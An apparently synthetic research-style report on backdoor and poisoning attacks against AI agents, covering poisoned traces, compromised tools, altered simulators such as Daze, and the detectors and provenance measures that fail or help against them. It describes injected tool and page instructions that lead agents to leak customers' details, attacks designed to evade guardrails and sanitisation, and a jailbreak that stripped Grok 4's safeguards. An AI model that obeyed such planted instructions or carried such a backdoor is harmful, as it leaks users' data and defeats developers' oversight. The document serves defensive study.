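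An attacker can also sit between a clean environment and the agent. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker changes the rewards and next states that reach the agent but doesn't change the environment's own rules. The agent learns as if the rules were different, but someone who inspected the environment would find nothing wrong. A tool server between an agent and a spreadsheet or browser is in the same position.

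The poisoned prompts that Guo and colleagues used in reinforcement learning also fall between a poisoned dataset and a poisoned environment. The attacker supplies a fixed file of questions and correct answers, which a developer can read, but the model writes the harmful replies itself. With eight attempts per prompt in each of five passes over the data, 200 prompts led to 8,000 attempts. As with a poisoned environment, the attack depends on the model sometimes producing the behaviour the attacker wants on its own. The developer can end the attack by removing the 200 prompts, but a model that has already trained on them needs separate treatment.

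### Comparing the routes at equal effort

No published study appears to compare a poisoned dataset with a poisoned environment at equal attacker effort. Boisvert and colleagues come closest, for the shop assistant. They tested both routes with 200 malicious traces and the same student model, and both succeeded in nearly every run. But the direct attack used a harmless passage as the trigger, while the test of the compromised tool used the full malicious instruction. Counting malicious traces also leaves out the work of producing them.

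Besides the two backdoors already compared, Guo and colleagues tested one planted through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences gives the reward. It was the least effective of the three, although the attacker had to poison both that model and the training data. All three used poisoned material that the attacker prepared in advance, so the comparison is weak evidence about environments. The triggers also differed, ranging from a single word to a long set of rules.

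Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of Daze with attacks that change rewards is not perfectly fair, because they gave all the attacks the same trigger rate and that rate does not count Daze's dazed steps. However, raising the rate of the earlier attacks did not improve them and often reduced the agent's ordinary performance.

Part of the problem is that effort has no common unit. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* measures an attacker's effort by how far the attack changes the rewards and transition probabilities. For a learner that receives a complete set of rules and plans with them, the measure covers the changes to those rules. For a learner that practises step by step, it is the average change per step. Neither measure reflects how hard it is to become a supplier, break into a tool or write convincing traces.

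The comparison is different if we count the work needed for each malicious trace. Changing a tool's answers takes about the same work whether the developer records 400 runs or 400,000, while someone who edits traces has to produce each malicious one. Changing the tool therefore has an advantage, though perhaps a small one, because Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a seller may not need many more poisoned examples as the dataset grows.

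A fairer experiment would use the same teacher, student, harmless trigger and number of malicious traces for environment and dataset poisoning, and would test each trained agent with the trigger alone. It would also record the access each attacker needed, the hours of work and the failed attempts. The results might well differ between a teacher that follows most injected instructions and one that resists them, because only environment poisoning depends on how the teacher responds.

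## Detecting compromise in data, environments and trained models

A developer can look for tampering in the traces, the environment that produced them, or the finished model. Malicious items are rare in all three, so a detector's false positive rate matters as much as its detection rate (the share of malicious items it flags).

### Screening traces with guardrail models

Guardrail models are language models that companies place around a chatbot to flag harmful requests and replies. Several are publicly available, so a developer might run one over traces before fine-tuning on them. Boisvert and colleagues used four guardrails to screen traces that an attacker had altered directly and traces from a teacher model that had followed injected instructions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of malicious examples that the guardrail flagged, and the second is the share of clean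 examples it flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail | Altered traces, web | Altered traces, shop | Misled teacher, web | Misled teacher, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

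Every guardrail caught less than 8% of the directly altered examples. Guardrails look for harmful content, and these examples contain very little. The trigger is ordinary text, and many agents have good reasons to send data to an outside address. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop conversations because they contain customers' addresses and card numbers, which is normal for a shop.

Traces from a misled teacher contain the attacker's instructions in full, which should make them easier to catch, but guardrail models often missed them. AprielGuard caught most of the web traces with no false alarms, but fewer than one in ten of the shop traces. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected text worked as a jailbreak on these guardrails. Any detector that is a language model faces this risk, because it has to read the attacker's text.

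GPT-OSS-Safeguard's result in the shop depends on how the researchers counted, because they credited a guardrail only when it flagged the message that contained the attack. The model kept flagging customers' card numbers but missed the tool output with the injected instructions. Deleting every trace with a flag anywhere in it would probably remove more than 20.8% of the malicious traces, but also about half of the clean ones.

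### What a flag is worth

Suppose a developer runs GPT-OSS-Safeguard over the web data, which has 45,000 clean examples and 454 malicious ones. It flags 7.46% of the malicious examples (about 34) and 9.32% of the clean ones (about 4,194). Reviewing the flagged examples at one minute each would take 70 hours, and only one in 124 would be malicious, compared with one in 100 in the unscreened data.

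The general formula is

> malicious share of flagged items = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the malicious share of the whole dataset, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Flagged items are more likely than average to be malicious only if d is larger than f. Here d is smaller, so deleting the flagged examples would raise the malicious share of the remaining data slightly, from 1.00% to 1.02%.

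AprielGuard has a lower detection rate on the same data but is more useful. It would flag about 14 malicious examples and 279 clean ones, so about one flagged example in 20 would be malicious. A developer who read 100 of the flagged examples would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one attack. The chance would be 63% with 100 examples picked at random from the whole dataset, and about 55% with 100 flagged by GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

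A developer who confirms one attack may be able to find the others. All the malicious examples in these experiments send data to an address that the attacker chose, so the developer could search the whole dataset for that address or for the passage that came before it. An attacker could make this search harder by varying the address and the passage, but the student model would then have a less consistent pattern to learn from.

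Some checks work without a guardrail. Boisvert and colleagues gave their web agent an extra action for contacting outside addresses, so the original data presumably contained no examples of it. Counting action types would then have shown 454 uses of an action absent from honest runs. This check would fail if the malicious action, such as changing an order, were already common in clean traces. Reading a random sample of conversations also works well when the poisoning rate is high. At 5%, the rate in the shop experiment with the compromised tool, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including a malicious conversation. Reading the sample takes about five hours at ten minutes per conversation.

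### Does enough poison survive the filter?

Boisvert and colleagues argue that filtering would not have stopped their attack on trace collection. They write that AprielGuard would leave 372 of the 1,242 malicious web examples, more than the 225 that produced the first measurable effect in their direct poisoning experiment. In the shop, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of 200 malicious traces, and 100 had been enough to have an effect there.

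With a detection rate of 69.3%, about 381 malicious examples would remain, not 372, which corresponds to a rate of 70%. This difference does not affect the argument, but the threshold of 225 does, because the backdoor only began to work at 225 examples and became reliable at 454. It is therefore unclear whether 381 examples would give the attacker a dependable backdoor or one that rarely activates. The filter would have needed to catch 82% of the malicious examples to leave fewer than 225.

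The threshold also comes from a different attack. In direct poisoning, the student had to learn to leak information in response to a harmless passage. The misled teacher's traces contain an explicit instruction, which the untrained student already obeyed in 41% of web runs, so fewer examples might be enough to make it obey almost every time. But a teacher that sometimes resisted would produce traces that train the student to resist. Boisvert and colleagues based their claim only on the count. They could have settled the question by fine-tuning a student on the filtered data.

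The argument is stronger for the shop, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard would also remove about half of the 3,800 clean traces, leaving roughly 1,890. The 158 surviving malicious traces would then make up 7.7% of the data, up from 5%.

All of these calculations assume that the developer deletes the flagged examples without looking at them. On the web data, the filter would fail as an automatic step but would still alert a developer who inspected the flags. AprielGuard would raise about 860 flags, all correct, and each flagged page would contain the same notice telling AI agents to register their goals. A developer who opened a few would see the pattern, find the remaining 381 examples with a text search, and stop collecting from the affected pages.

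An attacker can prepare for both uses because the four guardrails are public. Someone who sells traces can test them against the guardrails before delivery, and someone who controls a tool can test its output the same way. The detection rates in the table come from an attack that made no special effort to evade these guardrails, and a deliberate effort would probably lower the rates.

### Testing a simulator

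A developer who suspects the environment has to inspect it as well as the traces. Rathbun and colleagues did not test any defence against Daze, their altered simulator that punishes an agent for ignoring the trigger, and they write that no existing defence applies to it directly. They recommend code analysis for now, but do not consider it infallible. They also propose statistical tests that would link strange states to particular actions, and leave their design to future work.

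Code review has to concentrate on the code that passes the agent's actions to the physics engine. Daze tampers with this step by replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. It leaves the physics correct, so a reviewer who checked only the equations of motion would find nothing wrong. Many honest simulators also replace actions at random on purpose, so the reviewer has to find out what the replacement depends on. In an honest simulator, it should depend on a random number and perhaps a setting, but not on what the agent has just seen or done.

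If the code is closed, the developer can compare the simulator with a trusted, independent one. This is simple for software such as the shop's order database, because two correct versions return the same answer to the same call, so any difference needs an explanation. Physics engines round numbers and handle collisions differently, so two untampered simulations of a walking robot soon drift apart. To avoid this, the developer could copy the suspect simulator's state into the trusted one before every step and compare only the next step. Ordinary differences should then stay small, while a step in which the suspect simulator ignored the command would stand out. Legitimate random disturbances would also stand out, so the developer would have to switch them off first, and an attacker might design the tampering to stop when they are off.

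The remaining option is to run the simulator many times with varied actions and look for patterns. For example, an Atari simulator might openly take control away from the agent for eight steps at a time, starting at a random 1% of steps. An attacker could hide Daze among these interruptions, with a trigger on 0.3% of steps. Interruptions would then follow the attacker's target move 1% of the time and each of the other 17 possible moves about 1.3% of the time. A developer trying random moves would need about 400,000 of them to have a 90% chance of identifying the target move, allowing for the 18 comparisons. That is a small fraction of the 10 to 40 million steps on which Rathbun and colleagues trained their Atari agents.

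The moves must be random or deliberately varied, because an agent that has already learned the backdoor hardly ever causes an interruption.

This test is much harder for robots. Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has six motors, each of which takes a command between −1 and 1. A random command brings all six within 0.2 of the attacker's value of −1 about once in a million tries, so the tester would almost never see the action that escapes punishment. But Daze's disturbances get shorter as the action gets closer to the target, so the tester could check whether the length of each disturbance depends on the preceding command, which it usually has no reason to do in a simulator without a backdoor.

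Camera images could also help reveal a backdoor. Legitimate simulators add faults to the camera and disturbances to the motors, usually independently. If each affects 5% of steps, they coincide on about 0.25%, or 250 steps in 100,000. Daze marks the image whenever it is moving the robot at random, so marks and random movement occur together. With a trigger on 1% of normal steps and eight steps of random movement each time, about 7,000 steps in 100,000 would have both. A developer who can tell which images have a mark and which movements were random can easily measure the difference. But an attacker's mark may look nothing like the faults the developer thinks of checking, and a thorough search for any unusual feature would also find many harmless coincidences. Rathbun and colleagues expect that keeping the false positive rate low will be difficult.

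### Why the supplier's simulator hides the damage

Developers normally test a finished agent in the simulator used to train it. If the simulator stops inserting the trigger during the test, the agent behaves normally. Even if the trigger appears, developers may see nothing wrong, because Daze never executes the target action.

In the altered simulator for the Intersection task, for example, choosing to accelerate whenever it sees the trigger does not make an agent collide with the other robot, and the agent scores about the same as a clean one. A high score in the supplier's simulator is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, however many test runs the developer performs.

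The developer needs to combine the suspect simulator with an independent one, because the independent simulator's scenes do not contain the trigger. One way would be to record scenes from the suspect simulator, including the strange-looking ones, along with the agent's actions in each, and then execute those actions from the same positions in the independent simulator. A backdoored agent would accelerate on the triggered images, and the robots would collide in the independent simulator. The developer would not have to know the trigger, because the suspect simulator supplies it. This test would work only if the suspect simulator still produced triggers during recording and the independent simulator could reproduce the robots' positions.

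The same problem could arise with a language-model agent if one company sells both the practice environment and the tests. An altered tool server could accept a harmful call without recording it, and the database that the grader checks would then contain no trace of the call.

### Judging actions while the agent works

A company can also monitor the finished agent and stop it when it is about to do something harmful. Boisvert and colleagues added two guardrails to their backdoored agents and ended the task whenever one flagged an observation or an action. The first, LlamaFirewall, checks for prompt injections, insecure code and hidden characters. The second, Granite Guardian, was set to look for jailbreaks, harm and unethical behaviour.

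Neither stopped the heavily poisoned shop agent, which leaked data in every run, and the web agent's attack success rate fell only from 100% to about 94 or 95%. LlamaFirewall did better in one setting, when the 3-billion-parameter model moved from retail to airline tasks and its backdoor became less reliable. There it lowered the attack success rate from 54.6% to 36.8%, but it did not lower the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model. LlamaFirewall mistakenly ended at most about 3% of legitimate shop tasks, but this is weak evidence of its quality, because a guardrail that rarely raises an alarm will also raise few false ones.

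Boisvert and colleagues then used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 as judges:

| Judge | Web: attacks caught | Web: false alarms | Shop: attacks caught | Shop: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.09% | 0% | 87.50% | 59.32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.19% |
| GPT-5 | 29.09% | 0% | 23.08% | 34.29% |

As a judge, GPT-5 mini made no errors in the web environment, but in the shop environment it missed every attack and flagged nine in ten benign cases. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. An outgoing call is not harmful in itself, so a judge has to know what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far to recognise that the call is out of place.

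The judges' instructions may explain part of this. For the web tasks, the list of things to look for included attempts to move data out. For the shop tasks, it included jailbreaks, harmful instructions and insecure code, but not the removal of data, which was the attack the judges were supposed to catch. The judges also probably saw few cases, since 23.08% is 3 out of 13 and 87.5% is 7 out of 8. The large model's poor result on the web tasks is harder to explain, and it shows that developers cannot assume a more capable model will be a better judge.

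Each judge returned a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocked whatever scored above a threshold. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms in the shop but also caught fewer attacks. The experiment does not show whether any threshold would have given a usable result.

False alarms matter more in live use, where attacks are likely to be rarer than in these tests. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations and the trigger appears in ten of them. A judge that wrongly stops 1% of conversations would interrupt about 1,000 honest customers to catch at most ten attacks. If the judge instead checks each action separately and wrongly flags 1% of honest actions, about 10% of honest conversations with ten actions would set off an alarm. Even the perfect result on the web does not rule out a 1% rate, because no false alarms in 165 tasks, the size of the web test set, would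 still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

A company can avoid some of this by limiting what the judge checks. The shop's assistant might look up hundreds of records for every message it sends to an outside address, and only the outgoing messages need checking. Limiting the checks would also lower the cost, which Boisvert and colleagues consider high if a large model has to check every action.

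### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so in principle a developer could find it there without waiting for the trigger. *Watch the Weights*, a 2025 method by Zhong and Raghunathan, compares the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights. The result contains everything that fine-tuning changed.
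2. It breaks this change down into a small number of main directions, which account for most of it.
3. It runs the model on clean examples and records how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with each direction. This gives a normal range.
4. It flags any later input that falls outside the range.

If training planted a backdoor, one of the main directions may correspond to it, and the trigger should produce an unusually strong response along that direction.

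Boisvert and colleagues applied the method to their backdoored starting models after training them further on clean data. It caught 100% of the attacks, but it also flagged 97% of the honest shop tasks and 100% of the honest web tasks. An alarm on a web task therefore gave the developer no information, and an alarm on a shop task would raise the estimated odds of an attack by only about 3%.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the clean examples used to set the normal range. For the shop models, most of these were general examples of tool use, so the method treated the airline conversations in the test as abnormal. For the web agent, the clean examples were 10,000 traces from a different project that had used the same websites, but these traces were apparently still too different. The method might do much better with examples that closely match the agent's real work. A company could collect these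 during the first weeks of live use, as long as the trigger did not appear then.

The subtraction also needs a trustworthy starting model. If the downloaded model already contained the backdoor, subtracting it from the fine-tuned version mostly cancels the backdoor out of the difference. The developer would instead have to subtract the original model that the download claims to be based on.

Microsoft gives similar advice in response to Lazarus, its demonstration that editing a few neurons can plant a backdoor. According to Help Net Security, the company recommends comparing every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights slightly, so a few large changes stand out. Microsoft's researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look for them.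 But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and says reliable detection requires the original, unmodified model.

The comparison works better for edits like these than for backdoors from poisoned traces. A student that picks up a backdoor during fine-tuning does so through the same small updates that teach it to process returns, so there may be no cluster of large changes to find. The developer would then see only that fine-tuning had changed the model, as expected.

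Microsoft also recommends tests that try to uncover hidden triggers, but such a test has to include the trigger or something close to it, and the developer doesn't know the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* tries to reconstruct triggers from the model itself. Boisvert and colleagues cite it as a starting point for detectors suited to agents, where a harmful action looks harmful only in context.

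### Detectors that need a clean environment

Researchers have tested more defences on agents that play games, because these agents are small and quick to train. State sanitisation, proposed by Bharti and colleagues in 2022, cleans each observation before the agent sees it. It finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between observations from a clean environment, then rebuilds each new observation from those patterns alone. A white square in the corner of a game screen does not fit these patterns, so the rebuilt image should leave it out.

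The defence fails if the trigger resembles normal observations. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested this on Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. Sanitisation neutralised a white square used as a trigger, but not a brick missing from a place where play would never leave a gap. Collecting more clean observations or keeping a different number of patterns did not help. The procedure also took several days, longer than training the agent.

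Rathbun and colleagues got past the same defence in another way with Q-Incept, the attack that edits stored actions while keeping rewards in the normal range. On the Atari game Q\*bert, sanitisation reduced the attack success rate to 18% without much harm to the agent's score, but the cleaned image still contained a large remnant of the trigger. An attacker who knows the defence can run it in advance and train the agent to respond to the remnant. Against this attacker, every setting of the defence either let the backdoor survive or ruined the agent's play. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that BIRD, another general defence, has the same weakness, although the experiment they describe covers only sanitisation.

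Vyas and colleagues suggested watching the agent's neurons instead of its observations, because even a trigger that looks ordinary on screen has to change what the network does. They trained an agent to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, with a backdoor that made it walk into the lava when the lava squares formed a certain shape. They recorded the normal range of activity for 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger. Their detector raises an alarm when too many of these neurons leave their range during an episode.

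The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. It needs very little computing power, and most of the nine ranges the researchers tried worked well. However, they chose the best range and alarm threshold using results that included triggered episodes, which a real defender would not have. Their overall score of 0.94 is also consistent with a test in which half the episodes contained the trigger. If only one episode in 1,000 did, about 3% of the alarms would be real. This many false alarms may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and call a human operator, but they would be a nuisance in a car that handed over control in 3% of its journeys.

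The detector also requires the original, unmodified environment, which matters most when the simulator has been altered. Vyas and colleagues assume that the defender has this environment and that only the agent is suspect. That is reasonable for somebody who buys a finished agent and tests it themselves. A developer who trained the agent in a simulator like Daze has no such environment, so the detector would learn at least part of the agent's response to the trigger as normal. To use the detector, the developer would need a clean simulator, and could then train the agent there instead.

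## Recording and verifying where components come from

Several of the checks above compare a component with an original, such as the published weights of a base model or a clean copy of a simulator. A developer can make these comparisons only if they recorded which version arrived and kept a trustworthy copy. Provenance is a checkable record of where a component came from, who changed it and what developers built from it. When somebody finds a fault, developers can also use this record to trace which models the faulty component reached.

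### Hashes, signatures and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the shop hashes a file of traces on delivery and again before training, matching hashes show that nobody changed the file in between. Hashing each of the 4,000 traces separately would also show which trace had changed, and the hashes would take up only about 250 kilobytes.

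Matching hashes prove that two copies of a file are the same, but the original may already have been poisoned. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that security agencies from eight countries released in March 2026, warns that hash checks miss any change made before publication. For example, a file would still pass these checks if the seller had altered 100 traces before delivery.

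An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash listed next to it too. Digital signatures address this. The supplier uses a private key to turn the file's hash into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file.

Pinning a package to a version label such as "2.4" is weak protection, because an intruder can redirect the label, as attackers did with Trivy. Pinning to a hash avoids this problem. But a pinned package receives no security fixes until the developer updates the pin, and the developer also has to pin the package's dependencies.

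### Statements about how a package was built

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a build system produced a file, including the source code and settings it used. The open framework in-toto provides a common format for these statements, each of which identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. Sigstore simplifies signing by issuing a short-lived certificate to a build system that proves its identity, so the project does not have to guard a permanent private key.

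SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how far users can rely on such statements. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains the difference between two of its levels:

- **Build Level 2** requires a hosted service to run the build and authenticate the statement. Someone who publishes an impostor package under a similar name cannot produce a statement that names the real project's source code.
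- **Build Level 3** also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing credentials out of reach of any program that runs during a build.

With a reproducible build, anyone who builds the same source code gets an identical file, so an independent party can repeat the build and compare hashes. This can work for a container or a tool server, but it is much harder for a trained model. Large training runs add up numbers on many processors in varying order, and the rounding differences change the weights slightly. If the training environment includes a simulated customer, its replies also vary between runs. Even if an exact repeat were possible, it would cost as much as the original training, so developers have to rely on records of the training run.

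### Bills of materials and model documentation

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what one should contain for an AI system. For each model, the list includes the producer, the version, a hash and the earlier model the developer trained it from. For each dataset, it includes a hash, the origin and, if the data is synthetic, how it was made. The entries also state which components include or derive from others, so software can turn them into a graph.

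The list has no separate entry for training environments, graders or simulated users. A developer could describe them under a model's training method or a dataset's origin, but the list's examples of training methods are general terms such as "reinforcement learning from human feedback". One developer could therefore name the environments while another left them out, and both would have followed the list.

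Developers also publish documentation. A model card describes a model's purpose, training and limitations, and a data statement gives the background of a dataset. For purchased traces, a useful statement would name the teacher model, the tools it used and the filter that selected the runs. Producers write these documents themselves, and a signature confirms who signed a document but not that its contents are accurate.

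### Tracing a faulty environment package

Suppose a supplier sells the shop an environment package in which assistants practise returns and exchanges. The shop would need to record the following:

| Item | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Source version | Hash of the source code from which the supplier built the package |
| Container image | Hash of the image, since a label may later point to another image |
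| Tasks | An identifier and a hash for each task |
| Grader | Hash of the code; if a language model grades, also its version and instructions |
| Simulated customer | Version of the language model, its instructions and its settings |
| Teacher | Hash of the weights; for an online service, the version name and dates of use |
| Traces | An identifier for each trace, linked to its task, package version, teacher and reward |
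| Resulting checkpoint | Hash of the weights, linked to the starting model and everything used in the run |

Over several months, the shop uses three versions of the package and trains five models:

| Step | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace collection | Package 2.3, outside teacher | Traces 1 |
| 2. Fine-tuning | Base model, Traces 1 | Model A |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | Model A, package 2.3 | Model B |
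| 4. Reinforcement learning | Model A, package 2.4 | Model C |
| 5. Trace collection | Package 2.4, outside teacher | Traces 2 |
| 6. Fine-tuning | Base model, Traces 1 and 2 | Model D |
| 7. Trace collection | Package 2.5, Model D as teacher | Traces 3 |
| 8. Fine-tuning | Smaller base model, Traces 3 | Model E |

The shop then learns that a tool in package 2.4 contained instructions for agents to send customers' details to an outside server. It searches for every step that used package 2.4 and finds Model C and Traces 2. It then searches for every step that used either of those and finds Model D. Repeating the search from Model D finds Traces 3, and repeating it from Traces 3 finds Model E. The search ends there, with Models C, D and E on the list.

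If the shop had recorded only which package each model practised in, it would have found only Model C. Model E is the easiest to miss because its traces came from the repaired package, but its teacher, Model D, may have learned the leak from Traces 2.

The search identifies models that the fault could have reached, some of which may be harmless. Model E could have learned the leak only if Model D leaked data during step 7, which would probably have required the trigger to appear in that step too.

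Trace identifiers reduce the cleanup work. If only 60 of the package's 500 tasks use the altered tool, and the 4,000 runs in Traces 2 are spread evenly over the tasks, 480 traces are suspect. The shop can inspect those, delete them and train Model D again from the base model. Without identifiers, it might have to discard all 4,000.

The shop can also search backwards when it notices misbehaviour but doesn't know the cause. If C and D leak data and A and B do not, the shop can look for components that C and D share and A and B lack, and it will find only package 2.4. This works only after somebody has noticed the leak, and an unnoticed backdoor in A or B would mislead the search.

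A bill of materials that followed the G7 list might not be enough for either search. The entry for Model C could name Model A as its predecessor and reinforcement learning as its training method without mentioning package 2.4.

An intruder who can alter a container may also be able to alter the record of its hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partners including CISA and the FBI, recommends a signed database that lets users add entries and makes any change to earlier entries detectable. It advises developers to check the database's certificate before every training run and to abort the run if the check fails.

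Research has paid little attention to this kind of repair work. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and counted 452 proposed safeguards. Only 14 removed or repaired compromised components, and two supported recovery after an incident, a category that includes audit trails and warnings to downstream users.

### Valid credentials on malicious packages

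A signature identifies the signer, or at least the key, but does not show whether the signer meant harm. If the supplier planted the instruction in package 2.4, the package would still carry the supplier's genuine signature. The signature would help the shop prove where the package came from, but only after somebody had found the instruction.

An honest supplier's credentials can also end up on malicious code. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in the campaign that also reached Mistral AI's software. According to SLSA, the attack had three steps:

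1. The attacker proposed a change to the project from a separate copy. A badly configured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the real project's permissions.
2. This code placed altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's release process later read.
3. When the release process ran, the altered files took the build system's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

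The packages had valid attestations that named the correct repository and release process. A customer who checked that the packages came from the expected build system would have found nothing wrong.

Some reports said that the attestations met Build Level 3. The SLSA project disagrees because Level 3 forbids one build from altering another's cache, and it puts the package registry's built-in attestations at Level 2. The project is defending its own standard, but its reasoning is sound for this attack. It also notes that both runs that published malicious packages were marked as failed, so an alarm for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent rebuild would also have helped, because it would not have used the poisoned cache, so its output would have differed from the published packages.

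An attack on Red Hat's packages three weeks later would have defeated both isolation and rebuilding. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attacker used an employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to the source repositories without review. Red Hat's build system then built at least 32 packages with valid attestations from that code. Anyone who rebuilt the packages from the same source would have reproduced the malware.

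SLSA's newer rules for source code are more relevant to the Red Hat case. They record whether a project required reviews and who took part, and a customer can refuse packages that lack this evidence. But an attacker with enough stolen accounts can get past a rule requiring a second person, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM.

Truong-Le and colleagues conclude that provenance can reduce supply-chain risks but does not establish that a signed component is "behaviorally benign". They rely on other people's research and ran no experiment, but the conclusion follows from what the tools do. A package poisoned by its own author would still have a valid hash, signature and attestation.

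### Websites and remote tools

Developers can hash a container because they have the whole file. They cannot do the same for a live website or a tool on someone else's server, because its future responses do not exist yet.

NSA and its partners describe datasets that consist of lists of links, where the content can change even though the list is fixed. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain expire, anyone can buy the domain and replace the content. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 might be enough for one dataset. If the list's publisher stored a hash with every link, users could detect changed files and discard them. This doesn't work for pages collected directly from the open web, because there is no trusted original to hash.

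The agencies suggest trusting such content only if it appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to alter many of them. This might work for image captions, their example, but not for a tool that looks up one customer's order, because only one server can provide the answer.

The shop can still save what each page or tool returned, with the time and a hash. At ten calls per run and 5 kilobytes per response, 4,000 runs would need about 200 megabytes of storage.

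A snapshot contains only the responses to calls the teacher made, but an agent in reinforcement learning will make other calls. Developers who want a hashable environment for reinforcement learning therefore need a copy of the website or tool that runs on their own machines.

A remote tool's description is easier to check than its answers because it should rarely change. The agent's software can compare the description's hash with a recorded one at every connection and stop if they differ. Truong-Le and colleagues describe tools that behave well during inspection and change later. This check would catch some of them, but not those that change only their answers.

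### Integrity as well as secrecy

Much of the work on securing advanced models is about preventing the theft of their weights. Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the research group IAPS, argues that the integrity of models matters too, meaning that nobody has secretly changed the model, its training data or the systems that train and run it. A company could keep its weights secret and still release a model with a backdoor. He points out that RAND, a research organisation, has published a framework for keeping weights secret, but that no equivalent exists for integrity. Open base models have no secret weights to protect, but everyone who builds on them depends on their integrity.

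Banerjee opens by imagining that foreign operatives poison a coding agent that writes most American software. He doubts the attack would go unnoticed, because a trigger common enough to affect all that software would probably appear in testing. A rare trigger would be easier to hide but would reach fewer systems. This tradeoff limits a national attack more than an attack on the shop, where the attacker may only need the trigger in a few customer records.

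Banerjee's example from a real product was apparently accidental. The model Grok 4 was trained partly on posts from the social network X, which contained many jailbreak prompts by one well-known author. According to Banerjee, a short prompt with the author's online name was later enough to remove the model's safeguards.

Banerjee recommends signed records of how a company trained each model and on what data, with hashes at every stage. He also recommends regularly comparing the running model's hash with a reference, in case an intruder has swapped the weights. The company should keep the reference on a separate system, because an intruder who can replace the weights might otherwise replace it too. Banerjee expects crude tampering with weights to cause a sudden rise in the model's error. The Lazarus edits hardly affected ordinary performance, so they might not cause a noticeable rise, but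 any edit made after the company calculated the reference would change the hash.

Protected training records could also help with detection. Banerjee suggests running the finished model on its entire training set and looking for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would take little compute for the shop's 4,000 traces, although a search of the recorded actions might find the malicious action first, since the poisoned traces already contain it. For a model trained on trillions of words, rerunning the data would take a great deal of compute.

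### Official guidance and what developers disclose

The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners covers datasets for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It advises organisations to hash and sign data, have everyone who revises it sign the change, and ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate for traces that contain a backdoor it hasn't discovered.

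It also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but this would probably achieve little against backdoors, given the results of Souly and colleagues. It further recommends treating sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as ordinary drift, but a backdoor need not cause either kind of change.

NCSC-NZ and its partners also advise organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated machines until tests are complete, and to keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general list for software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the agencies behind it, says that the list applies to all software but that AI systems may need additional entries.

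There is less public evidence about what developers record beyond logs of tool calls like HUD's. Anthropic's disclosures suggest fairly detailed records, since the company could identify which models and kinds of environment its error with the graders had affected. The disclosures do not show whether the records also include the supplier's package version or the model that played the simulated user. Laboratories may well keep such details privately, because they need them to investigate failed training runs. But no laboratory has publicly shown that it could trace a bought environment through every later model, as the shop did with package 2.4.

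## Isolating environments and limiting damage

A signed package with complete records can still contain a malicious tool, so developers also limit what each component can access. They need separate barriers for their own computers, their training data and the finished agent.

| What the barrier protects | Source of the danger | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's computers, keys and model weights | Code inside a supplied environment | Disposable containers or virtual machines, blocked outbound traffic, no real credentials |
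| The training data | Pages, tools and graders that outsiders can change | Frozen copies of websites, quarantine of new environments and their traces, separate approval for grader changes |
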